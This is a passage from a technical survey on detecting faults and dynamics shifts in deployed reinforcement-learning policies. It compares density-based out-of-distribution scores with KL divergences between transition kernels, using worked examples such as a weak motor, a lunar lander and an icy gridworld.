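$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{s-s_i}{h}\right).$$

With a Gaussian bump and a small bandwidth, the nearest recorded state dominates the sum, and the score is roughly the squared distance to that state divided by $2h^2$, plus a constant. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) saves time by summing only over the nearest neighbours. Mittag and colleagues add a small $\epsilon$ to the density before taking the logarithm, which caps the score at $-\log\epsilon$. States beyond a certain distance then all get nearly the same score, so the detector still flags them but no longer shows how far away they are.

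The main difficulty is the dimension of the state, $d$. Halving the bandwidth while keeping the same number of recorded states under each bump requires $2^d$ times as much data. That is 256 times as much for a lunar lander with eight readings, and about 8.4 million times for a vector of 23 numbers. In practice, engineers either compress the state first or keep the bandwidth wide, which blurs the boundary between visited and unvisited states.

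### Flows

A normalising flow is a neural network $f$ that turns a state into a vector $z = f(s)$ of the same length and can also be run backwards. Training adjusts $f$ until the transformed states look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of the original state then follows from the change-of-variables formula,

$$\log \hat p(s) = \log \mathcal{N}(f(s);\, 0, I) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\right|.$$

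The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around $s$. RealNVP makes this term easy to compute. Each layer splits the vector in two, keeps the first half $u$ unchanged, and replaces the second half $v$ with $v \odot e^{\alpha(u)} + \beta(u)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are ordinary networks and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The log determinant of the layer is the sum of the entries of $\alpha(u)$.

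*Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Bi-manual Visuomotor Policy* (2025) contrasts these networks, which give exact likelihoods, with diffusion models, which need many rounds of refinement to generate a sample. There is also a continuous version, in which a learned velocity field $v_u$ moves a point $x_0$ from the Gaussian to the data as $u$ runs from 0 to 1. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its density as

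$$\log p_1(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot v_u(x_u)\, du.$$

The integral adds up how much the field spreads points apart along the path. Flow matching trains the field without maximising the likelihood, but computing a density afterwards still requires numerical integration for each point.

*Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) scores a proposed action without computing its density. It trains a flow on expert actions given camera images, takes a single backward step from the proposed action towards the Gaussian, and uses the squared length of the resulting vector as the score. This requires one pass through the network. However, the score omits the term for how the flow stretches space, and a single step only approximates the true starting point, so the score is a distance in the network's own coordinates. The method also scores the action given the image,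 so it does not test whether the image itself is familiar.

### Reconstruction error in place of density

An autoencoder compresses the state to a shorter code and then tries to rebuild it. Trained on healthy data, it should rebuild healthy states well and others badly, so the score is the squared error $\lVert s - g(f(s)) \rVert^2$, where $f$ is now the compressing network and $g$ the rebuilding one. This score doesn't use a density, and it can disagree with the density score. For example, suppose a linear autoencoder compresses the knee bend and body height readings to one number, the position along the line on which body height is minus knee bend.

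| State (knee bend, body height) | Half the squared Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$, an ordinary crouch | 0.5 | 0 |
| $(1, 1)$, a bent knee with a high body | 10 | 2 |
| $(10, -10)$, an impossibly deep crouch | 53 | 0 |

The autoencoder has learned which readings go together but not how large they usually are. Nonlinear autoencoders can also miss out-of-distribution inputs, and Mittag and colleagues warn that an expressive one sometimes reconstructs them with little error.

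Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, offer another kind of reconstruction, but computing a likelihood from them is slow. The calculation runs through the whole denoising sequence, about 1,000 steps for each state-action pair in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, and strictly speaking gives only a lower bound on the likelihood. At 50 control steps a second, a robot's monitor would need about 50,000 network passes a second.

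Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, avoid this with a single denoising step. They train one diffusion model on the states of a data set and another on the actions given the states. To score a state, they add noise of strength $\sigma$ and ask the model to recover the original:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \lVert s - \epsilon_\theta(s + \sigma\epsilon,\, \sigma) \rVert_2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoising network. In a region with plenty of data, the network has learned where clean states lie and moves the noisy state back towards them. Elsewhere it tends to move the state towards the data it knows, which leaves a large error. The score depends on the random noise, so the same state can get different scores on two occasions, and Wang and colleagues recommend several noise levels rather than one.

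This method and the four density estimators in the model-based policy paper are used for offline RL, which trains a policy on a fixed data set. The scores steer the new policy away from regions the data do not cover, so "OOD" there means outside the data set, whether or not the environment has changed. Wang and colleagues use the state score to judge whether an unfamiliar action would lead to a familiar state, and penalise the action if it would not. Their main evidence is the return of the resulting policies, which shows at most indirectly how quickly an alarm would follow a fault. They also set the threshold at a percentile of the training errors, which would be too low for a monitor.

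### Rare phases of a healthy run

A low-density state does not indicate a fault if every healthy run passes through it. Suppose the first 20 steps of a 200-step episode are a start-up phase, such as a robot standing up. A motor fails at step 100, but the robot keeps walking through the same states as before. The 20 start-up states get higher anomaly scores than all the others because they are rare in the record. The other 80 healthy steps have the same distribution of scores as the 100 faulty ones.

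A randomly chosen faulty step therefore loses to a start-up step every time and beats an ordinary sound step half the time. The AUROC is

$$0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40.$$

The detector looks worse than guessing, but its scores contain no information about the fault. Matched-time AUROC compares steps 101 to 200 with the same steps of a fault-free episode and correctly gives 0.5.

The start-up phase also makes the alarm threshold hard to set. It accounts for 10 per cent of healthy steps, so a threshold at the 95th percentile of healthy scores falls among the start-up scores. Healthy episodes then average about ten alarms each, all in the first 20 steps. Raising the threshold above the start-up scores stops these alarms, but the monitor then detects a fault only if it pushes the robot into states even rarer than those of standing up.

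Mittag and colleagues measured this kind of drift on healthy flights of the lunar lander. They labelled every step after the first third of each flight as anomalous, although nothing had gone wrong, and computed each detector's AUROC. A score that didn't drift would get 0.5. The kernel density score got 0.376 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.267 to 0.492), and the Mahalanobis score got between 0.64 and 0.68. The flights therefore looked more normal over time by the kernel density score and less normal by the Mahalanobis score. The landing may explain this, because a lander close to the ground has nearly the same readings at every step. Those readings form a dense cluster, which makes them look normal under a kernel estimate, but the cluster can lie far from the average state of the whole flight, which makes them look abnormal by Mahalanobis distance.

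The effect is large enough to make comparisons between methods misleading. In a pilot test with a single policy and within-episode AUROC, Mittag and colleagues found a gap of 0.09 between a detector that uses the action and a version that uses only states. With matched-time scoring and several policies, the gap was 0.010.

Fitting a separate distribution for each time step would remove the problem in principle. But thirty healthy flights give at most thirty states per step, and a Gaussian over the lander's eight readings has 44 parameters. This approach also works only if healthy runs follow the same timetable, and the runs of a robot that waits for people to get out of its way do not.

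### High density and typical states

A state can have a high density without being typical, and this mismatch grows with the number of readings. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has 17 readings and 6 action values, so a state-action pair contains 23 numbers. Suppose these numbers follow a standard Gaussian. The log density of a point $x$ is then $-\frac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$ plus a constant. The first term is 0 at the centre and averages $-23/2$ over random samples, because each squared number averages 1. The centre is therefore 11.5 nats denser than a typical sample, or about 99,000 times as dense.

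Samples from a 23-dimensional standard Gaussian almost never fall near its centre, even though the density is highest there, because that region has very little volume. Most samples lie about 4.8 from the centre, and fewer than four in a million lie within 2. If a fault replaced every reading with its average, the monitor would receive the centre itself and report the lowest possible anomaly score, even though healthy operation practically never produces that vector.

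A two-sided test catches this case. It raises an alarm when $\lVert x \rVert^2$ falls below 11.7 or above 38.1, since 95 per cent of healthy samples lie between those values. Averaging the scores over a window narrows the healthy range, though by much less than if successive states were independent.

The two-sided test can still miss a fault in a single reading, because the score adds all the readings into one number. A vector with 4.8 in one place and 0 in the other 22 has almost exactly the density of a typical sample, yet the chance that a given healthy reading lies that far from its mean is less than two in a million. Smaller faults are also harder to detect among many readings. If one reading shifts by three standard deviations, the average score rises by 4.5 nats. The standard deviation of a healthy score is 0.7 nats with one reading and 3.4 nats with 23, so the same shift amounts to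 6.4 standard deviations with one reading but only 1.3 with 23. An engineer who expects faults in single sensors may do better with a separate check on each one.

Density also depends on the scale used to record a quantity. If the logarithm of a wheel's speed follows a standard Gaussian, the density of the logarithm peaks at a speed of 1, but the density of the speed itself peaks at 0.37. Neither is objectively the most normal speed. When a flow or kernel estimate covers dozens of readings, these choices of scale can reorder the scores without anyone noticing.

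### Changed dynamics in familiar states

Policies correct errors, and a policy that corrects them well hides the fault from a state density. Let $x_t$ be the distance of a joint from its target. The motor's health is $h$, and the policy commands a correction proportional to the error, $a_t = -k x_t$. With noise $\varepsilon_t$ of standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + h a_t + \varepsilon_t = (1 - hk)\, x_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

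In the long run the variance of $x_t$ is $\sigma^2 / (1 - (1-hk)^2)$. Suppose first that $k = 1$. The variance is then $\sigma^2$ with a sound motor ($h = 1$) and $1.33\,\sigma^2$ with a motor at half strength ($h = 0.5$). Halving the motor's strength therefore increases the joint's typical error by 15 per cent, and a density score distinguishes the two cases with an AUROC of 0.55.

If $k$ is $4/3$, the factor $1 - hk$ is $-1/3$ with the sound motor and $+1/3$ with the weak one. The squares are equal, so the variance is $1.125\,\sigma^2$ in both cases and the distribution of states is identical. Any detector that scores one state at a time therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, however much data the engineers collect. A dynamics model would detect the difference, because it predicts that the next error will average $-x_t/3$, and the weak motor produces an average of $+x_t/3$.

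Real policies seldom cancel a fault this exactly. But engineers often vary friction and motor strength during training so that the robot behaves the same way under all of these conditions, and the better this works, the less a state density can detect. The severe Cartpole disturbances of Haider and colleagues are probably an example of this.

Adding the action to the density does not help here, because the action is $-k x_t$ and carries no information beyond the state. Similarly, Mittag and colleagues found no discernible benefit from adding a joint state-action occupancy score to their transition-based detector. Scoring pairs of successive states does help, since the correlation between them changes from $-1/3$ to $+1/3$. This raises the average squared Mahalanobis distance of a pair from 2 to 2.5. The increase is only a quarter of the squared distance's standard deviation for healthy pairs,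 so the monitor would need a long window to detect it.

Mittag and colleagues also expect density detectors to miss a communication fault that makes every observation arrive up to ten steps late, because each reading is still a genuine state from a moment earlier.

### Unfamiliar states with predictable transitions

A state density is most useful when the physics is the same but the agent is in an unfamiliar state. Suppose an operator releases the lunar lander from a height six standard deviations above its training average. Gravity and the engines work as before, so a dynamics model that has learned how thrust changes speed can still predict each step accurately, because height plays no part in that calculation. Prashant and colleagues likewise note that detectors that look for changed transitions cannot identify an unfamiliar state as the cause of the trouble.

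The height alone adds 18 nats to the density score on the first step when the score uses a Gaussian fitted to independent readings. This warning is useful because the policy network has never processed such a height and may fire the wrong engine. The dynamics model's prediction error can stay at its normal level throughout, even as the craft tips over, if the model still predicts well at the angles the craft reaches.

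## KL divergence between environment models

A state density misses a weak motor if the policy corrects for the fault and keeps the robot in familiar states. The fault still changes the transition kernel, so a monitor can compare the kernels themselves. Aljalbout and colleagues define the gap between a simulator and reality in this way, as a divergence between the two environments' transition dynamics, with a separate term for their sensors. They leave the choice of divergence open. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one state-action pair is

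$$D(s,a) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{deploy}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big) = \int P_{\text{deploy}}(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(s'\mid s,a)}{P_{\text{train}}(s'\mid s,a)}\,ds'.$$

For discrete states, a sum replaces the integral. The log ratio is positive for next states more likely in deployment and negative for those less likely. Its average is never negative and is zero only if the two kernels agree at that state-action pair. If the log ratio averages 1 nat per transition, the odds that the environment has changed grow about 2.7-fold per step in a typical run.

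A robot passes through many state-action pairs, so a single figure for the whole environment needs an average. The natural weights are the policy's occupancy in the deployed environment, $d^{\pi}_{\text{deploy}}$:

$$\bar D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}_{\text{deploy}}}\big[D(s,a)\big].$$

This formula includes the policy $\pi$, so $\bar D$ depends on the policy as well as the two environments. A large value does not necessarily mean that the agent performs badly. Aljalbout and colleagues define the loss of performance as a separate gap.

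### The chain rule for trajectories

The KL divergence between whole trajectories is a sum of these per-step terms. The derivation starts from the trajectory ratio given earlier, in which the frozen policy's terms cancel. The logarithm of that ratio is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{train}}(\tau)} = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{deploy}}(s_0)}{\rho_{\text{train}}(s_0)} + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P_{\text{train}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

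Now average both sides over trajectories from the deployed environment. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions, and the first term on the right becomes the KL divergence between the starting distributions. For step $t$, hold $s_t$ and $a_t$ fixed and average over the next state, which gives $D(s_t,a_t)$. Then average over the pairs that the agent reaches at that step. The result is

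$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{deploy}}(\tau)\,\|\,p_{\text{train}}(\tau)\big) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\text{deploy}}\,\|\,\rho_{\text{train}}) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}\big[D(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

With the undiscounted occupancy over $T$ steps, the sum is $T\,\bar D(\pi)$. If the policy has changed since the training record was made, the policy terms no longer cancel, and each step adds the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. The trajectory divergence is then positive even if the environment is unchanged, so a monitor should use the kernel terms alone.

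The same rule applies to any joint distribution. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits a joint KL divergence into the divergence over some of the variables plus conditional terms that cannot be negative. Discarding part of a record can therefore lower the divergence but never raise it.

If the actions are left out, the KL divergence between two environments can be zero even when their dynamics differ. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for training a policy in one environment so that it works in another with different dynamics. In one of the paper's gridworlds, the commands "up" and "down" had opposite effects in the two environments at one particular state. The data came from a policy that picked actions uniformly at random, so the distribution of next states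 given the current state was the same in both environments, and the KL divergence without the actions was zero. The paper's method, which uses the action, succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, while an earlier method whose classifier did not receive the action failed in every trial.

### The same fault under different policies

Take a joint that moves along a line, where $s$ is its position and $a$ the commanded movement. In training the next position follows $\mathcal{N}(s+a,\,0.1^2)$. In deployment the motor has 80 per cent of its strength, and the next position follows $\mathcal{N}(s+0.8a,\,0.1^2)$. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance, so

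$$D(s,a) = \frac{(0.2a)^2}{2\times 0.1^2} = 2a^2.$$

| Command $a$ | Shift in the expected next position | KL divergence per step | Steps needed for 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 250 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

Five nats correspond to odds of about 150 to 1, and the faster they accumulate, the shorter the detection delay can be.

Suppose the policy always commands half the remaining distance to a target, and the target is 1 unit away. The first command is 0.5 and yields 0.5 nats. The weak motor leaves the joint 0.6 units away, so the next command is 0.3 and yields 0.18 nats, and so on. The whole movement yields about 0.78 nats. After the joint arrives, the policy only corrects for noise, and the average falls to 0.0078 nats per step. One such movement therefore provides about as much evidence as 100 steps of holding still, so an engineer who suspects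 a weak motor can gather evidence faster by scheduling a few large movements.

Eysenbach and colleagues simulated a robot arm with one joint that worked in the training environment but not in the target environment. They trained a policy in the training environment for 100,000 steps without regard to the target, and tracked an estimate of $\log(P_{\text{deploy}}/P_{\text{train}})$ on the policy's transitions. The estimate fell steadily, which suggests that the policy was learning to rely on that joint. They then added the log ratio to the reward as a penalty, and after about a million training steps the estimate had returned to zero, although neither environment had changed. A low $\bar D$ can therefore mean that the environments are alike, or only that the policy avoids the actions whose effects differ.

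### The two directions

KL divergence is not symmetric. $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{deploy}}\,\|\,P_{\text{train}})$ is large when deployment produces next states that were rare in training, and $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{train}}\,\|\,P_{\text{deploy}})$ is large when next states that were common in training have become rare. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) uses both directions to compare simulated users with real ones. A high KL divergence from real to simulated users means the simulator does not reproduce behaviours that real users show, and a high value in the other direction means it produces behaviours that real users do not.

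The gridworld used earlier to test the condition of Prashant and colleagues shows how the two directions of the KL divergence differ. In training, a move succeeds with probability 0.9 on the ordinary floor and 0.4 on the icy cell, where a failed move slides the agent sideways. The table gives values in nats for one move. Its last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from each kernel to an equal mixture of the two.

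| Situation in deployment | Deployment to training | Training to deployment | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floor, as in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Icy cell, as in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary floor, moves now succeed half the time | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary floor, failed moves now push the agent backwards | infinite | infinite | 0.07 |
| Icy cell has dried out, moves always succeed | 0.92 | infinite | 0.27 |

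The KL divergence is zero in exactly the two situations where the kernel is unchanged. Prashant and colleagues' condition, by contrast, flagged the unchanged icy cell and missed the last two changes.

An infinite value means that a single observation can be conclusive, but that observation may not come soon. On the floor that pushes the agent backwards, the first backward push proves that the floor has changed, because training never produced one. Only one move in ten produces a push, so the monitor waits ten moves on average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, reflects this wait and has its smallest non-zero value on this floor. On the dried-out cell, the infinite value comes from the sideways slides, which no longer happen. A monitor cannot observe a missing slide, only successful moves, each of which yields 0.92 nats of evidence.

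The two directions also differ when only the noise changes. If the standard deviation of the joint's noise doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 in deployment, the divergence is 0.81 nats from deployment to training but 0.32 from training to deployment, because errors that are common with the larger noise are very unlikely with the smaller noise. The weak motor gives the same divergence in both directions at any one state-action pair, but the trajectory divergences still differ because the weak motor approaches the target more slowly and the policy keeps issuing larger commands. Ignoring noise, one movement of length 1 gives 0.78 nats with the deployed occupancy and 0.67 with the training occupancy.

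A monitor's data come from the deployed environment, so it naturally uses the KL divergence from deployment to training. Eysenbach and colleagues use the opposite direction because their policy learns in the training environment and the penalty has to apply to transitions there.

### Infinite values and near-deterministic dynamics

*Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the convention that the KL divergence is infinite when the first distribution gives some probability to an event that has none under the second. Dynamics with very little noise often produce very large divergences. At a command of 0.5, the weak motor shifts the expected position by 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 nats with a noise of 0.1, 50 with a noise of 0.01, and 5,000 with a noise of 0.001. With no noise it is infinite, although the expected position is off by the same 0.1 in all four cases. *The Geometry Behind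 Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) states that, in the limiting case, two distributions concentrated on different single points have an infinite KL divergence however close the points are.

Very noisy dynamics cause the opposite problem. *Decoding cell signaling via optimal transport and information theory* (2026), a study of how cells transmit signals, points out that the KL divergence measures squared displacement relative to the variance. The divergence therefore tends to zero if the noise grows while the displacement stays fixed.

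Many physics simulators are deterministic unless someone adds noise. The KL divergence between the kernels of two such simulators is infinite whether their gravity is set to 9.80 and 9.81 or to 9.8 and 20, so it cannot rank the two changes. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes a similar problem with learned models. If a model's predictions do not overlap with the true next states, the KL divergence is infinite and gives no guidance on how to improve the model. For this reason, *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the KL divergence with a transport distance, which measures how far the next states have moved.

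An infinite KL divergence can be useful for detection, because if the training environment really had no noise, one transition that deviates from it would prove that something had changed. In practice, rounding and imperfect models cause small deviations even on machines that are working normally, so the divergence has to be computed from a model that includes some noise. Eysenbach and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs sufficiently random training dynamics, and they suggest adding noise or combining several training environments. The result then depends on how much noise is added. For a shift of 0.1 between two noise-free simulators, adding noise of 0.05 gives 2 nats and adding noise of 0.2 gives 0.125, so a published KL value is hard to interpret without its noise level.

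Eysenbach and colleagues' theory also assumes that every transition possible in the target environment is possible in the training one. This excludes the backwards push, and with it the most obvious source of infinite divergence from deployment to training. A monitor can't rely on this assumption, because a fault may well produce transitions that never occurred in training. The assumption fails in one of their own tasks, where a running robot meets an obstacle that the training environment lacks, and bouncing off it is possible only in the target. Their method still worked, which is reassuring for policy training but doesn't provide an estimate of the divergence.

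### Fitting a model to each environment

A monitor has to estimate both kernels from data. Kong and colleagues point out that in continuous spaces one cannot collect a batch of next states for a fixed state-action pair, because the robot practically never returns to exactly the same state with exactly the same action. Any estimator of $D(s,a)$ therefore has to share information between neighbouring pairs.

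The direct approach is to fit one probabilistic dynamics model to the training record and another to the deployment log. Each model maps a state and action to a mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the next state. For Gaussians over $d$ readings, the divergence has a closed form:

$$D(s,a) = \tfrac12\Big[\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{deploy}}\big) + (\mu_{\text{train}}-\mu_{\text{deploy}})^\top \Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}(\mu_{\text{train}}-\mu_{\text{deploy}}) - d + \log\frac{\det\Sigma_{\text{train}}}{\det\Sigma_{\text{deploy}}}\Big].$$

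The second term is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two predictions, and the others account for changes in the noise. The engineer estimates $\bar D(\pi)$ by averaging the formula over the state-action pairs in the deployment log. The values at individual pairs also indicate where the environments differ, for example only at large knee torques.

Two models fitted to the same environment will differ, so the estimated divergence is positive even when nothing has changed. For HalfCheetah, for example, a linear model that predicts the 17 readings from the 23 numbers of a state-action pair has 391 coefficients. Suppose the training model is perfect, the noise level is known, and the engineer fits the second model to $n$ steps from an unchanged robot. The average estimated divergence on those steps is $391/(2n)$ nats. After 1,000 steps that is about 0.2, or ten times the 0.02 nats that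 the weak motor produces at a command of 0.1. The error can be larger for a neural network, which has many more parameters, and a monitor usually has little deployment data when a fault begins. To correct for the error, the engineer can apply the same procedure to fault-free runs of the same length and compare the new estimate with the estimates from those runs.

A simpler idea is to fit only the training model and check how probable the deployment data are under it. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) describes such a measure, called compliance. It is the average probability that the samples from one task could have come from the other, and one minus the compliance can serve as a distance. However, this distance also depends on how random the environment is, so it can be above zero when nothing has changed. If compliance is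 computed for the next state given the state and action, the unchanged icy cell scores $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$, for a distance of 0.66, and the unchanged ordinary floor scores 0.82, for a distance of 0.18. The average negative log probability has the same flaw, because it equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the deployed kernel. Randomness affects the prediction error of a single dynamics model in a similar way.

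### Training classifiers instead of models

Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the log ratio of the kernels without modelling either one. They pool transitions from the two environments and train two classifiers to predict where each item came from. Let $c(s,a,s')$ be the estimated probability that a full transition came from deployment, and $c(s,a)$ the corresponding probability given only the state and action. Bayes' rule gives

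$$\log\frac{c(s,a,s')}{1-c(s,a,s')} = \log\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(s'\mid s,a)}{P_{\text{train}}(s'\mid s,a)} + \log\frac{d_{\text{deploy}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{train}}(s,a)} + \log\frac{n_{\text{deploy}}}{n_{\text{train}}},$$

where $d_{\text{deploy}}$ and $d_{\text{train}}$ are the frequencies of the pair in the two data sets, and $n_{\text{deploy}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of transitions. The same quantity for $c(s,a)$ equals the last two terms. Subtracting it leaves the log ratio of the kernels:

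$$\log\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(s'\mid s,a)}{P_{\text{train}}(s'\mid s,a)} = \log\frac{c(s,a,s')}{1-c(s,a,s')} - \log\frac{c(s,a)}{1-c(s,a)}.$$

The average over held-out deployment transitions estimates $\bar D(\pi)$. The average over training transitions, with the sign reversed, estimates the divergence in the other direction.

In the weak motor example, suppose that 10 per cent of the pooled transitions come from deployment and that the pair $s=0$, $a=0.5$ is twice as common in the deployment log as in the training record. An ideal classifier that receives only this pair gives a probability of 0.18 that it came from deployment. The joint then moves to 0.4, the expected position for the weak motor, and an ideal classifier that receives the full transition gives 0.27. Both probabilities are below one half because training data dominate the pool, but their log odds differ by 0.5, the exact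 log ratio of the kernels at that point. Using only the full-transition classifier and correcting for the 10 per cent share would give an estimate of 1.19 nats. The extra 0.69 would come from the pair being twice as common in deployment.

Eysenbach and colleagues found that policies trained without the second classifier performed considerably worse. They had far fewer transitions from the target environment than from the training environment, so they added noise to the classifiers' inputs to prevent overfitting. Too little or too much noise hurt performance.

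They tested the full method on three simulated robots with a joint disabled in the target environment, and on the running robot with the obstacle. On three of the four tasks, it matched or exceeded a policy trained directly in the target environment while using 5 to 10 times less target data. Two methods that learn a dynamics model did well on the simpler robots but poorly on the four-legged Ant, whose state has 111 readings. Telling transitions apart was probably easier there than predicting all 111 numbers. These results are returns, so they support the divergence estimate only indirectly.

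A monitor would have to train the classifiers during deployment and retrain them as new data arrive. It would also have to compute the average on held-out transitions, since a flexible classifier can memorise which items came from deployment and produce a spurious difference. If the supports don't overlap, a perfect classifier's log odds grow without limit, and the finite estimate from training depends on when training stops and how much noise the engineer adds.

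### Local divergences with 5,000 deployment transitions

*Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) gives some idea of how much data the classifiers need. The goal was a policy for a simulator with altered physics, given 1 million transitions from the original simulator and 5,000 from the altered one. At 50 control steps a second, 5,000 transitions are 100 seconds of operation. The paper's method, LoDADA, selects which of the million transitions are similar enough to be useful.

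LoDADA sorts the altered simulator's transitions into 30 or 50 clusters with similar next states, and assigns the original transitions to the nearest cluster. In each cluster, a small classifier learns to predict, from the state and action alone, which source a transition came from. Its log odds, corrected for the number of transitions from each source, give an estimated KL divergence for the cluster. The method keeps 90 per cent of the original transitions in low-divergence clusters, 80 per cent in the middle group and 70 per cent in high-divergence clusters. It also gives less weight in training to transitions whose own estimated divergence is large.

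The tests used four simulated robots, with gravity or friction multiplied by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5, for a total of 32 tasks. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. LoDADA scored a total of 1,207.05, an average of about 38 per task. The next best method scored 1,045.00, and the learning algorithm LoDADA builds on scored 894.82 when given the same mixed data without filtering. LoDADA was best on 18 tasks. Almost a fifth of its lead over the next best method came from one task, HalfCheetah with five times normal gravity, where it scored 71 against 40.

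Xia and colleagues also removed part of the 5,000 transitions. Performance stayed fairly stable with half of them gone, and dropped more noticeably when only 10 to 20 per cent remained. With 50 clusters, the full dataset averages 100 transitions per cluster and 10 per cent of it averages 10, which is very few for training a classifier. Policies were also worse with 10 or 100 clusters than with 30 or 50, since large clusters mix different dynamics and small ones contain too little data.

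The estimate inside each cluster compares which states and actions lead to a given next state, whereas the kernel divergence defined above compares which next states follow from a given state and action. Xia and colleagues justify the substitution with an identity in which the two divergences differ only by the difference between the entropies of the next states. This identity fails for the usual KL divergence. Suppose a draught carries a drone into the left half of a room with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in the other, and otherwise into the right half, whatever the drone does. The KL divergence between the kernels is 1.76 nats. But within each half of the room, the preceding states and commands have the same distribution in both data sets, so the estimate is zero. The next-state entropies are also equal, so the identity would wrongly make the two divergences equal.

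Changes in gravity and friction are less extreme, because the next state still depends on the previous one. A falling robot that reaches a given speed under stronger gravity must have been falling more slowly a step earlier, and the classifier can detect this. The good results are therefore compatible with the flaw, but a monitor built on the same estimate could miss any disturbance that overrides the agent's actions.

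### Divergence inside a world model

A KL divergence can also provide an alarm without any model of the deployed environment. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use agents whose policy is trained inside a learned simulator of the environment, called a world model. Theirs, DreamerV2, summarises the past in a vector $h_t$ and represents the current camera image $x_t$ by a compact code $z_t$. It computes the distribution of this code in two ways, once from the history alone and once from the history and the image. The score is the KL divergence between the two:

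$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big).$$

In familiar surroundings, the history predicts the image well, so the score is low. Both distributions come from networks fitted in the training environment, so the score measures surprise and does not estimate $\bar D(\pi)$.

Zollicoffer and colleagues replace the usual threshold with a comparison. Let $h_0$ be an empty history. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds

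$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0,x_t)\big).$$

This difference measures how much closer the model gets to the answer it would give with both image and history when it has only the image, rather than neither. After successful training, the prediction from history alone should normally differ from that full answer by less than this amount. The rule has no threshold to tune, which is convenient, but it therefore offers no way to trade false alarms against detection delay.

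Trained agents ran for 300 episodes in each altered version of several Atari games, gridworlds and simulated robots. The KL score had a false alarm rate of at most 1 per cent in every unaltered environment, while the recurrent detector of Danesh and Fern averaged 28 per cent on the robots and 31 per cent on the games. The KL score reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 when cars in the game Freeway became invisible and when friction was increased for a walking robot. It reached only 0.51 on a running four-legged robot with altered damping, with an average detection delay of about 90 steps for lower damping and 113 for higher. The detector of Danesh and Fern did no better there, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.49. One likely reason is that damping changes each movement only slightly compared with the spread of the model's own predictions, and the model had to infer the movement from images.

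When the training data are narrow, such a score can flag ordinary scenes as novel. In one experiment, an agent in a gridworld with a door learned to walk from the left side of the map to a goal on the right, and the researchers then disabled the goal. Only transitions that involved the disabled goal counted as novel, but the detector also flagged ordinary scenes that the agent had rarely met in training, and its accuracy was 0.49. When the researchers kept the environment and the change the same but trained the agent with starts on both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91.

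## Distances between whole decision processes and their link to return

Some distances between MDPs stay finite when KL divergence is infinite, as it is for noise-free simulators. Some also include the reward, which makes it possible to bound the change in return.

### Transport between next states

The Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich distance, is the least work it takes to turn one probability distribution into another, where work means probability moved times distance moved. For discrete states it is the solution of a linear program:

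$$W_1(P,Q;d)=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}\,d(i,j)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j\lambda_{ij}=P(i),\quad \sum_i\lambda_{ij}=Q(j).$$

Here $\lambda_{ij}$ is the probability moved from state $i$ to state $j$, and $d(i,j)$ is the weight per unit of probability moved, which the engineer has to choose.

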